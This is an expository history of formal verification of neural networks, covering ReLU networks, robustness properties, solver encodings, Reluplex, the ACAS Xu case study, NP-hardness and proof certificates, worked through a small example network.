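# Automated reasoning and neural networks: verifying learned systems and producing proofs of their correctness

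## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Automated reasoning uses programs to derive logical or mathematical conclusions by rules that guarantee the conclusions are correct. Neural network verification applies such programs to prove that a trained network's outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set, or to find an input for which they don't. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the work up to then, traces the demand for verification to safety- and security-related systems, where networks had few uses because engineers had no effective way to guarantee what a network would do. Researchers made the first attempts in the early 2000s, mostly with aircraft in mind. Machine learning now also guides programs that search for proofs.

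### A network as a function

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its units (neurons) sit in layers, and each layer works only on the numbers that the layer before it produced. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, goes in as 784 numbers. Ten numbers come out, one score per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the label that the network gives the image. A single layer computes

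output = σ(W · input + b)

where W is a table of numbers (the weights), b is a list of constants (the biases) and σ is the activation function. Training picks the weights and biases from examples. Verification starts after that and takes them as fixed.

Without the activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one linear formula. Most verification research deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input z is above zero, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The function is linear within each of these two phases, which makes ReLU networks tractable for the methods in the rest of this history.

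A very small network will serve as the worked example from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and it computes:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

For the input (0.5, −1), z1 is −0.5, so the first ReLU is inactive and outputs 0. The second ReLU is active because z2 is 1.5, and y is 1.5.

Real networks have thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can tell how they will behave by reading the formula. This went from an inconvenience to a research field because of a finding by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for a small change that would maximise its prediction error. The network mislabelled the changed images, even though the change was hardly perceptible. The same change could also fool a different network trained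 on a different part of the data, so the weakness was not an accident of one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that on some datasets the human eye could not tell the altered image from the original.

Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The problem persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a paper from February 2026, concerns the type of network that long dominated image recognition.

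### Properties and verdicts

To prove a network correct, people must first define correct behaviour, and for most networks they can't do so in full. A programmer can prove that a routine computes factorials because mathematics defines the factorial. No comparable definition exists for recognising a cat, and Albarghouthi (2021) points out in his textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that people use learning for such tasks because they cannot write the definition down. They can still write down a partial requirement, which the field calls a property (or specification).

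A property has two parts. The precondition describes a set of inputs. The postcondition describes what the outputs must satisfy for every input in that set. Leofante and colleagues write this as a formula, for a network ν:

for all x and y: if pre(x) and y = ν(x), then post(y)

The most studied property is local robustness. The precondition allows every input x within a distance ε of a given input x0, and the postcondition requires the correct label to keep the highest score. In Albarghouthi's version, x0 is an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, each pixel may change by at most 0.1, and the label must stay the same.

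Other properties come from knowledge of the task. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. Its logic originally filled a 2-gigabyte lookup table, which neural networks compressed to 3 megabytes, according to Katz's lectures *Verification of Machine Learning Programs* (2018). One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet from a fast-flying aircraft. These networks choose the action with the lowest score, so a low score here favors doing nothing about a distant intruder. Albarghouthi adds that properties this specific need a domain expert, who may still miss cases, and he thinks asking the right question is harder than answering it.

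For the example network, the precondition is just that x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. Two postconditions will recur:

- y ≤ 3
- y ≤ 2.5

The true maximum of y is 2, so the network satisfies both.

Testing checks only some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. If every pixel of the digit image may stay as it is or move one grey level up or down, there are up to 3^784 possible images, a number with 375 digits. The example network takes real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible inputs. Katz makes the same objection to certifying ACAS Xu by simulation, which covers only a finite set of encounters. A proof that covers every input is sometimes short. In the example network, y is never negative, because it is the sum of two ReLU outputs and a ReLU never outputs less than 0. A million test runs would support this claim but not prove it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network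 Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to prove a property of its own toy network. Most properties are harder to prove, and covering every input takes much more computation than testing.

The program that does this computation is a verifier. It takes a network and a property and gives one of three verdicts:

- Holds: every allowed input satisfies the postcondition.
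- Violated: some allowed input breaks it. That input is a counterexample.
- Unknown: the verifier could not decide, either because time ran out or because its method was too coarse.

The coarseness comes from approximation. To save time, many verifiers compute a set that contains all the outputs the network can produce and possibly some that it can't. If the whole set meets the postcondition, the property holds. If part of the set violates it, the property may still hold, because the network may never produce those outputs. For the example network, a method that could show only y ≤ 3 would leave y ≤ 2.5 undecided, although both are true.

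A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines a complete verifier as one that never answers "unknown" and answers "violated" only when the property is violated. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. But an unsound verifier is worse than none, because its users may rely on false guarantees.

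The scoring rules of the field's yearly competition reflect this. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### The solvers underneath

To check whether a property holds for all inputs, verifiers usually search for a counterexample, which is an input x that meets the precondition but gives an output that fails the postcondition. For the property y ≤ 2.5, the query is whether x1 and x2 exist in [−1, 1] with y > 2.5. If such values exist, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the values are a counterexample. If none exist, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. Four older kinds of solver are suited to queries in this form.

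Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. A modern solver guesses a variable's value and works out the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it records a new rule that excludes the combination of guesses that caused it.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends Boolean satisfiability to formulas whose basic statements, such as x ≥ y, come from a theory like real arithmetic. The solver treats each statement as a true-or-false variable and assigns it a value, and a second component checks whether those values are consistent with the theory.

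Linear programming (LP) finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, or determines that no values satisfy them. Everything in a ReLU network except the ReLUs can be written as linear constraints.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) adds variables that must be whole numbers, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record which phase a ReLU is in. The solver first ignores this restriction. If it gets a fraction such as 0.5 for one of these variables, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1.

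ReLUs make verification hard. If the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and LP can solve the problem easily. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of phases. The example network has four, and a network with a few hundred neurons can have too many to list. Verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with simple upper and lower limits on inputs and outputs, as Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) recall in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Much of the work on verifiers has therefore gone into avoiding as many of these combinations as possible.

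### Counterexamples, proofs and trust

NP-completeness matters here as much for checking solutions as for running time, because a solution to a problem in NP is quick to check once someone has it. Suppose a verifier reports that the example network violates the property y ≤ 1.5 and gives the input (1, 1) as a counterexample. Anyone can run the network on that input and get z1 = 2, z2 = 0 and y = 2. This shows that the property is false, regardless of how the input was found or how many bugs the verifier has.

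Now suppose the verifier reports that y ≤ 2.5 holds. This time there is no input the user can run to check the answer. The verdict rests on a search through every case, and a user who sees only the word "holds" must trust that the search skipped nothing and that no rounding error affected the result. Isac and colleagues raise this asymmetry at the start of their 2022 paper. To their knowledge, no neural network verifier at the time could back an UNSAT answer, which means that the property holds, with a proof. Yet this is the verdict people want from verifiers, since certifying a system such as an aircraft requires evidence that its properties hold.

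The competition's organisers generally don't know the right answer to a problem in advance. When two tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because it can produce its counterexample and the other tool has nothing comparable to show. This rule is sensible, but it catches a false "holds" only if some competitor finds a counterexample.

Even counterexamples can be difficult to check because of rounding. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits, while verifiers often treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a paper on the field's language for writing properties. Near the boundary of a property, the two methods can disagree about whether it holds. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's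 limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changed the problem, because one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a valid counterexample to the loosened one. Since 2026 the input must meet its limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of one standard program. If that output misses its limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample cannot overrule another tool's verdict that the property holds.

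The remedy for the other side of the asymmetry is to make the verifier hand over evidence. A certificate is data that lets a simple program confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a tiny one for ordinary Boolean formulas. Four conditions on two variables are to hold at once:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

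The certificate has two steps. The first is "x must be true, by 1 and 2": if x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, which would violate condition 2. The second is "contradiction, by 3 and 4": since x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true, which violates condition 4. The four conditions are therefore unsatisfiable. Finding these steps may have taken a long search, but checking them requires no search because each step lists the conditions it uses.

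A proof checker is a program that follows the steps of a proof and accepts or rejects the result. It is useful only if it is much simpler than the verifier, as Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. They consider it nearly infeasible to prove directly that a mature verifier is correct, but feasible to do so for a small checker. Certificates for networks work on the same principle, with arithmetic in place of true and false, and verifiers began to produce them in 2022. They can be huge because their size depends on how many cases the verifier had to split. That number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

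A proof checker reduces how much must be trusted, but doesn't eliminate the need for trust. The trusted base is the software, hardware and assumptions that must still be right for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean. The first checker for neural network proofs used floating-point arithmetic, so it was open to the same doubt it was meant to remove, and Desmartin and colleagues wrote theirs to replace it. Philipp, whose checkers serve general-purpose solvers, publishes a list of what his users must trust, including the core of the theorem prover that checks his proofs, the compilers, and the small programs that read the input files. Those small programs matter because a valid proof can be about the wrong problem. He found one solver whose valid proofs refuted a different problem from the one in its input.

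A proof about a neural network rests on additional assumptions. One is that the verifier and the machine that will run the network interpret its file in the same way. Roy and colleagues report that ONNX, the standard format for such files, still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Another assumption is that the specified property is the right one. Philipp locks each specification after review so that the AI agents that write his proofs cannot weaken it, but he concedes that reviewers can lock a wrong specification.

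## 2001 to 2017: from general solvers to a solver built for networks

Some researchers date the formal study of neural networks to 2001, when Zakrzewski published a mathematical analysis of a network's accuracy. Leofante and colleagues credit him with the first analytical approach, but he had no verifier. A 2003 survey concluded that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification". The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) quotes this conclusion, and the first relevant paper its author found in the software verification literature was from 2010.

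### Abstraction and refinement

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) dealt with networks that had one hidden layer and used the logistic function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The property to verify was always that the output stays between a lower and an upper limit for every allowed input. No solver can decide every such question exactly, because arithmetic with functions like this one is undecidable.

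Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the curve with a staircase of boxes. The logistic curve is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, so over any stretch of width p it rises by at most p/4:

σ(x + p) − σ(x) ≤ p/4

A box p wide and p/4 high can therefore contain the curve over that stretch. In the resulting abstract network, a neuron may output any value in the box, and linear constraints can describe the boxes. If the abstract network's outputs always stay within the safe range, so do the real network's.

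An input on which only the abstract network leaves the range is a spurious counterexample. Their tool, NeVer, dealt with it in a loop:

1. Build the abstract network for the current width p.
2. Have a solver search for an input on which the abstract network leaves the safe range. If none exists, the property holds.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on that input. If it leaves the range too, the property is false.
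4. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious. Divide p by 1.1 to get smaller boxes, and start again.

The test case was an industrial robot arm. A network with three hidden neurons predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 m of the centre. NeVer proved that the predictions always stay within 0.575 m, and it found a real input whose prediction lies beyond 0.55 m. The wide range therefore came from the network itself, not from the use of boxes. The network could overshoot its training range by 20 cm, although the standard statistical estimate put its typical error at 2.4 cm.

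These runs took less than seven seconds each, but smaller boxes took much longer. For a range of 0.65 m, the solver took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. The loop therefore starts with coarse boxes and refines them only when necessary.

Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to repair the network. Such an input shows where a slightly less precise network would fail. They added one such input to the training data, labeled with the correct position from a simulator of the arm, and retrained the network. The range they could prove shrank from 0.575 m to 0.4 m, and a second round brought it to 0.355 m. For comparison, they trained ten networks per round with a random extra input instead. The best of these reached 0.47 m in the first round and 0.4 m in the second.

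Most tasks have no simulator to supply the right answer, so in the automated version NeVer labelled each spurious counterexample with the network's own output. Retraining on these labels reduced the range to 0.45 m, even though the method sounds circular. The result comes from one experiment on one tiny network, and Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for it. They also found that retraining could lose a previously proved range, so a repaired network needs a new proof.

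*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020) used the refinement loop without the staircase approximation, to reduce the size of the network to be verified. The method merges a large network into a smaller one that over-approximates it, verifies the smaller one, and refines it when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. This made Marabou, a newer verifier, significantly faster.

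### Tens of neurons, and a reason to want more

Pulina and Tacchella (2012) later ran the leading SMT solvers on such problems, which they described as an outstanding challenge for these solvers. They also extended their method to local robustness. But the networks stayed small. Leofante and colleagues put the limit of this early work at tens of activation functions, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, put it at a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

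Adversarial examples revived neural network verification because they gave verifiers a property to prove, local robustness, that requires little knowledge of the task. Katz says in his lectures that people repeatedly trained networks to resist known attacks, and then new attacks broke the defences. A proof of local robustness covers all attacks within the stated distance, including those not yet invented.

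By this time most networks used ReLUs, and researchers tried several shortcuts for verifying them. Bastani and colleagues (2016) considered only regions so small that every ReLU stayed in one phase, which turned the problem into linear programming. Huang and colleagues replaced the infinite neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points and could handle a network with about 1.25 million parameters. Katz and colleagues objected that tiny regions capture only an approximation of the property, and that a proof over finitely many points assumes the network behaves correctly between them.

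### The example network, case by case

An exact method has to deal with both phases of every ReLU. The example network computes z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its two ReLUs have four phase patterns, and within each pattern y is a linear function:

| ReLU of z1 | ReLU of z2 | Inputs with this pattern | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
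| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, none of these functions can exceed 2, and the input (1, 1) gives 2. The maximum of y is therefore 2, so both y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5 hold. Finding the largest y in each row is a linear program, so the proof consists of four easy problems.

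Each additional ReLU can double the number of rows, because either of its phases can combine with every pattern of the others. With 300 ReLUs, there can be up to 2^300 rows, a number with 91 digits. Many patterns may be impossible in a particular network, but the verifier has to determine which. An SMT solver given each ReLU as an if-then-else statement may end up checking the cases one at a time, and Katz and colleagues observed this in practice.

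Mixed-integer programming puts all the cases into one problem. Let h1 be the output of the first ReLU. Its input z1 lies between −2 and 2. A new variable d, which must be 0 or 1, records the phase:

- h1 ≥ 0
- h1 ≥ z1
- h1 ≤ 2d
- h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 − d)

If d = 1, the constraints h1 ≥ z1 and h1 ≤ z1 imply h1 = z1, so the ReLU is active. If d = 0, the constraints h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≤ 0 imply h1 = 0, so the ReLU is inactive.

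The solver begins by letting d be a fraction. Adding up the two constraints that contain d gives h1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2. The output h2 of the other ReLU has the same kind of limit, so

y = h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2 + 4)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

This proves y ≤ 3 without fixing the phase of any ReLU. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the solver has to split into cases. With the first ReLU inactive, y = h2 ≤ 2, which settles that case. With the first ReLU active, the bound is still 3, so the solver also splits on the second ReLU, and y is at most 2 in both new cases. The proof takes three cases instead of four. On larger networks, such savings determine whether a verifier finishes.

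The constant 2 in the constraints must be at least as large as the largest absolute value z1 can take. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) note that such constants are guaranteed to exist for every neuron only if every input is bounded. A constant larger than necessary is still correct but weakens the bound on y. With 100 in place of 2, the solver could conclude only that y ≤ 101 before its first split.

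### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a solver that puts off the case analysis for as long as it can. Its name combines ReLU with simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and adjusts these values until each lies within its limits, while keeping every equation true. If a value is outside its limits and no other variable in its equation can move in the direction that would help, the constraints have no solution.

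Reluplex treats a ReLU's input z and output h as two separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. It works as follows:

1. Set every variable to 0, so that all equations hold.
2. While some variable is outside its limits, correct it as simplex would.
3. Once all variables are within their limits, look for a ReLU whose h differs from max(0, z). Repair it by changing either z or h. If this pushes another variable outside its limits, go back to step 2.
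4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case with z ≥ 0 and a case with z ≤ 0.
5. Stop with a counterexample if all the limits and all the ReLUs are in order. Stop with a proof if every case has ended in a contradiction.

Suppose that the property for the example network is y < 1.5. The solver then looks for an input with y ≥ 1.5. One possible run goes like this:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | y |
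|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: y is too small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y and h1: now h1 disagrees with z1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Raise z1 and x1: now x1 is above 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Lower x1 and raise x2: now h2 disagrees with z2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Raise h2, and y with it: everything fits | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

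The solver found the counterexample (1, 0.5) without splitting on the phase of any ReLU. For y ≥ 2.5 no solution exists, and repairs alone could go on forever, so the solver has to split into cases where each ReLU is either active or inactive. If both are active, for instance, y equals 2x1, so x1 would have to be at least 1.25, which is above its upper limit.

Two additions made this practical. First, the solver keeps deriving tighter limits for its variables, and a ReLU whose input can no longer be negative, or no longer positive, needs no split. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs. Second, the solver traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If it is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

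For speed, Reluplex used floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions. A large network can require millions of simplex steps, and exact fractions would have made each step at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 0.000001. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence without guaranteeing soundness, and they named externally checkable proofs as a possible remedy.

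### The ACAS Xu study

The 45 networks in the test came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. There was one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each took five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and had 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Leofante and colleagues report 1,800 ReLUs for this study in their survey, perhaps because they counted 300 for each layer.

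Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three queries in about a second each and timed out on the other five, apparently whenever it had to split. The encoding they gave Gurobi used a very large constant where the example above has a 2, so Gurobi probably started from weak bounds. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against that encoding than against mixed-integer programming in general.

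They then checked ten properties that mattered for the aircraft:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for doing nothing is at most 1,500 | 45 | held on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: doing nothing is never the worst-rated action | 36 | violated on 35, held on 1 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never advise doing nothing | 42 | held | 8 hours |
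| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: never advise doing nothing | 42 | held | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | 1 | held | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: advise doing nothing | 1 | held | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory: advise "weak left" again or nothing | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
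| Intruder nearby after a "weak right" advisory: advise a strong left turn | 1 | held | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away, in a different network and region: advise doing nothing | 1 | held | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample for the "weak left" property was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team later judged this behavior acceptable and attributed those violations to a fault in the property.

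Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one network at five inputs. At one of them, Reluplex found an adversarial example within a distance of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. The slowest of these proofs took about four hours. They could prove robustness for all inputs only on small networks, because checking that property requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

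The ACAS Xu networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier exact methods had handled, and they became a standard test for later verifiers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex algorithm to convolutional networks.

### Why the problem is hard

An appendix to *Reluplex* contains a proof that verification is NP-complete. It starts from 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The proof turns any such formula into a ReLU network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

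- "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three are 0, and otherwise exactly 1, however many of them are 1.
- A final neuron adds up the results of all n clauses, and the property asks whether the sum can reach n.

The sum reaches n only if every clause is true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do that.

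One gap remains because a network's inputs can be any real numbers, such as 0.5. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added a small circuit that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small number ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that this forces x to be close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it doesn't, because every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. For example, with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0. Their replacement requires ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) to equal 1/2, which is true only for x = 0 and x = 1.

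Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the theorem, which states that a counterexample is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had argued that one can run the network on the counterexample, but this is quick only if its numbers are reasonably short, and they had given no reason why short ones should exist. Sälzer and Lange guess the phase of each ReLU instead of the input. Fixing the phases leaves a linear program, and a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution with short numbers.

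The theorem still holds after these repairs, and it has been strengthened. Verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. But if the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs the network has, because the difficulty comes from choosing the phase of each ReLU.

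The networks in the hardness proof exist only to encode logical puzzles, so the proof doesn't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. The ACAS Xu results are mixed. Reluplex never came close to splitting on all 300 ReLUs along one branch (it went 69 deep in the search that found the "weak left" counterexample), but five of its searches timed out. The theorem is also about finding counterexamples. Theorists expect that some true properties have no short proof, which matters if a verifier has to output its proof.

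### Other encodings of the same period

Several groups were working on exact verification in 2017, and Leofante and colleagues sort the resulting papers by the types of network they cover. Ehlers handled networks that combine ReLUs with max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values and is common in image recognition. A verifier can split max-pooling, like a ReLU, into linear cases, with one case for each value that could be the largest. Tjeng and Tedrake used mixed-integer programming to prove local robustness for networks with the same two operations.

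Binarised networks, in which the weights and the values passed between layers are all +1 or −1, can be translated exactly into Boolean logic. A neuron outputs +1 if enough of its inputs agree in sign with their weights. With three inputs and a threshold of 0, at least two have to agree, which can be written as "a and b, or a and c, or b and c", where each letter means that one input agrees with its weight. In 2017 researchers translated binarised networks in this way and used ordinary SAT solvers to check their robustness. The same approach could also check whether two networks give the same output on every input. The translation leaves no real-number arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot affect the solver, and SAT solvers could already produce certificates. However, the method works only for networks trained in this restricted form.

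## 2018: the proposed exchange between the two fields, and the sorting of existing methods

In 2018 Leofante and colleagues collected 17 papers that applied solvers to neural networks, 11 of them from 2017. They sorted the papers by type of network and type of property, and argued that the two research communities should start working together.

### Two communities "separated at birth"

Machine learning and automated reasoning both belong to artificial intelligence, but Leofante and colleagues call them "separated at birth" and describe research in the two fields as largely independent.

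Machine learning had the funding and the famous successes, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its researchers judged networks mostly by accuracy. Leofante and colleagues cite a 2018 talk in which the computer scientist Percy Liang noted that this encourages good average behaviour. Such a network can still fail on the rare inputs an attacker looks for. Automated reasoning had made steady but less spectacular progress. Engineers used its tools to verify hardware, software and communication protocols, but could not use them to handle image-recognition networks with millions of parameters.

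Leofante and colleagues thought each field could supply what the other lacked. Automated reasoning would give machine learning proofs of correctness, and perhaps explanations that would make networks acceptable in regulated areas such as medicine. In return, it would get a hard new class of problems, which could become a "new driving force" for its theory and tools. They also suggested combining the fields more closely by building verification into training and using learning to support verification.

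Examples of both combinations already existed. In 2010, NeVer passed its spurious counterexamples back to the training program to repair a network. In the other direction, Gopinath and colleagues (2017) used clustering, a learning technique that groups similar data points, to divide the input space into regions. A verifier then checked each region separately, which replaced one global problem with many smaller local ones.

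The survey ends with four directions for research:

- **Common standards and interfaces.** Learning tools and verifiers should be easy to connect and to exchange. Repairing a network, for instance, requires the verifier to send counterexamples to the training program.
- **Benchmark collections.** Most papers had their own case studies, so nobody could compare their results. The main exception was MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits.
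- **Hybrid reasoning methods.** General-purpose solvers on ordinary hardware were unlikely to verify large networks. New tools should handle curved activation functions and complex architectures, and perhaps run on the processors that train the networks.
- **Learning models that can be verified.** Where safety or security matters, researchers should train networks that work well and are still feasible to verify.

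Researchers have since acted on all four. They now have a standard language for specifying properties, a yearly competition with shared benchmarks (3,618 problems in 2026) and methods for training networks that are easier to verify. The prediction about a new driving force is harder to assess. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition run on graphics processors and use methods specialised for networks. Verification has therefore produced new reasoning tools, but whether it has improved the general solvers the field started with is less clear. Several leading verifiers still use Gurobi, the commercial mixed-integer solver, for some of the work.

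### Other accounts of learning and reasoning

*From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Amel, 2019) describes the same separation. Kay R. Amel is the pen name of a French working group, and 12 researchers contributed to the paper. They write that three decades of specialisation had left many researchers in each field largely ignorant of the other. They also reject the usual explanation that reasoning deals with symbols and knowledge while learning deals with numbers and data. Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain knowledge as a graph of probabilities, belong to both fields.

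The group's comparison of how the two fields treat hard problems helps explain why it is difficult to verify a network, which means answering an exact question about a model trained only to be good enough. Reasoning requires an answer that follows from the premises, even if finding it may take exponential time, while people in learning often accept a good enough model because even the one that best fits the examples may not be right.

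Amel's paper is a broad inventory of places where the fields meet. Ganesh, Seshia and Jha (2023), in *Machine learning and logic*, cover less ground and name three kinds of combination:

1. Learning inside a solver, for example to choose which proof rule to apply next.
2. Learning combined with deduction to write or verify programs. A learner proposes a candidate, a reasoning tool checks it, and the learner uses the result to improve its next proposal.
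3. A solver inside a learning system, where it corrects the network's answers during training or use.

Ganesh and colleagues see what they call a corrective feedback loop in all three. One component makes a guess and another corrects it until it is acceptable. NeVer's refinement of its boxes fits this description. Ganesh and colleagues explicitly left out neural network verification, however, because they considered it too new to tell which methods would dominate. Leofante and colleagues had put this topic at the centre of the exchange five years earlier.

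### Three kinds of property

Leofante and colleagues found that all published work concerned three kinds of property: invariance, invertibility and equivalence.

An invariance property, the kind discussed so far, requires the output y = ν(x) to satisfy post(y) whenever the input x satisfies pre(x). A global invariance property covers the network's whole input domain. If the example network accepts only inputs between −1 and 1, y ≤ 2.5 is a global property. A local invariance property covers a particular region. For example, y stays between 1.3 and 1.6 if each input moves by at most 0.1 from (0.5, −1) and remains in the domain. The distinction is not sharp, because the precondition of a global property can also restrict the inputs to a region. The survey lists the ACAS Xu study under both headings.

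Invertibility reverses the question and asks which inputs lead to a given output. The survey prints this formula:

for every y there is an x such that: if post(y) and y = ν(x), then pre(x)

This formula doesn't express the intended property. An "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any x whose output differs from y makes the statement true. The example network can't produce every output from 0 to 3, but the formula for that claim still holds at y = 3, because the input (0, 0) gives 0. Every network with at least two different outputs satisfies the formula, regardless of the precondition and postcondition.

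A version that does express the idea is:

for every y: if post(y), then there is an x with pre(x) and y = ν(x)

For the example network, this is true of the outputs from 0 to 2, because the input (y/2, 0) gives the output y, but not of the outputs from 0 to 3.

Leofante and colleagues add that proving invertibility may be less interesting than finding one input for one given output, and their formula for this task is correct. The input (0.75, 0) gives the output 1.5, but no input gives 2.5. Searching for such an input has the same form as searching for a counterexample, so an ordinary verifier can do it. If the verifier proves that no input gives 2.5, it has proved the invariance property "y is never 2.5". Proving invertibility is harder because it requires a suitable input for every output in an infinite set.

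Equivalence compares two networks, ν and ν′:

for all x, y and w: if pre(x), y = ν(x), post(y), w = ν′(x) and post(w), then y = w

If exact equality is too strict, the formula can require y and w to differ by less than a tolerance. The practical use is to replace a large network with a smaller one that needs less memory and energy.

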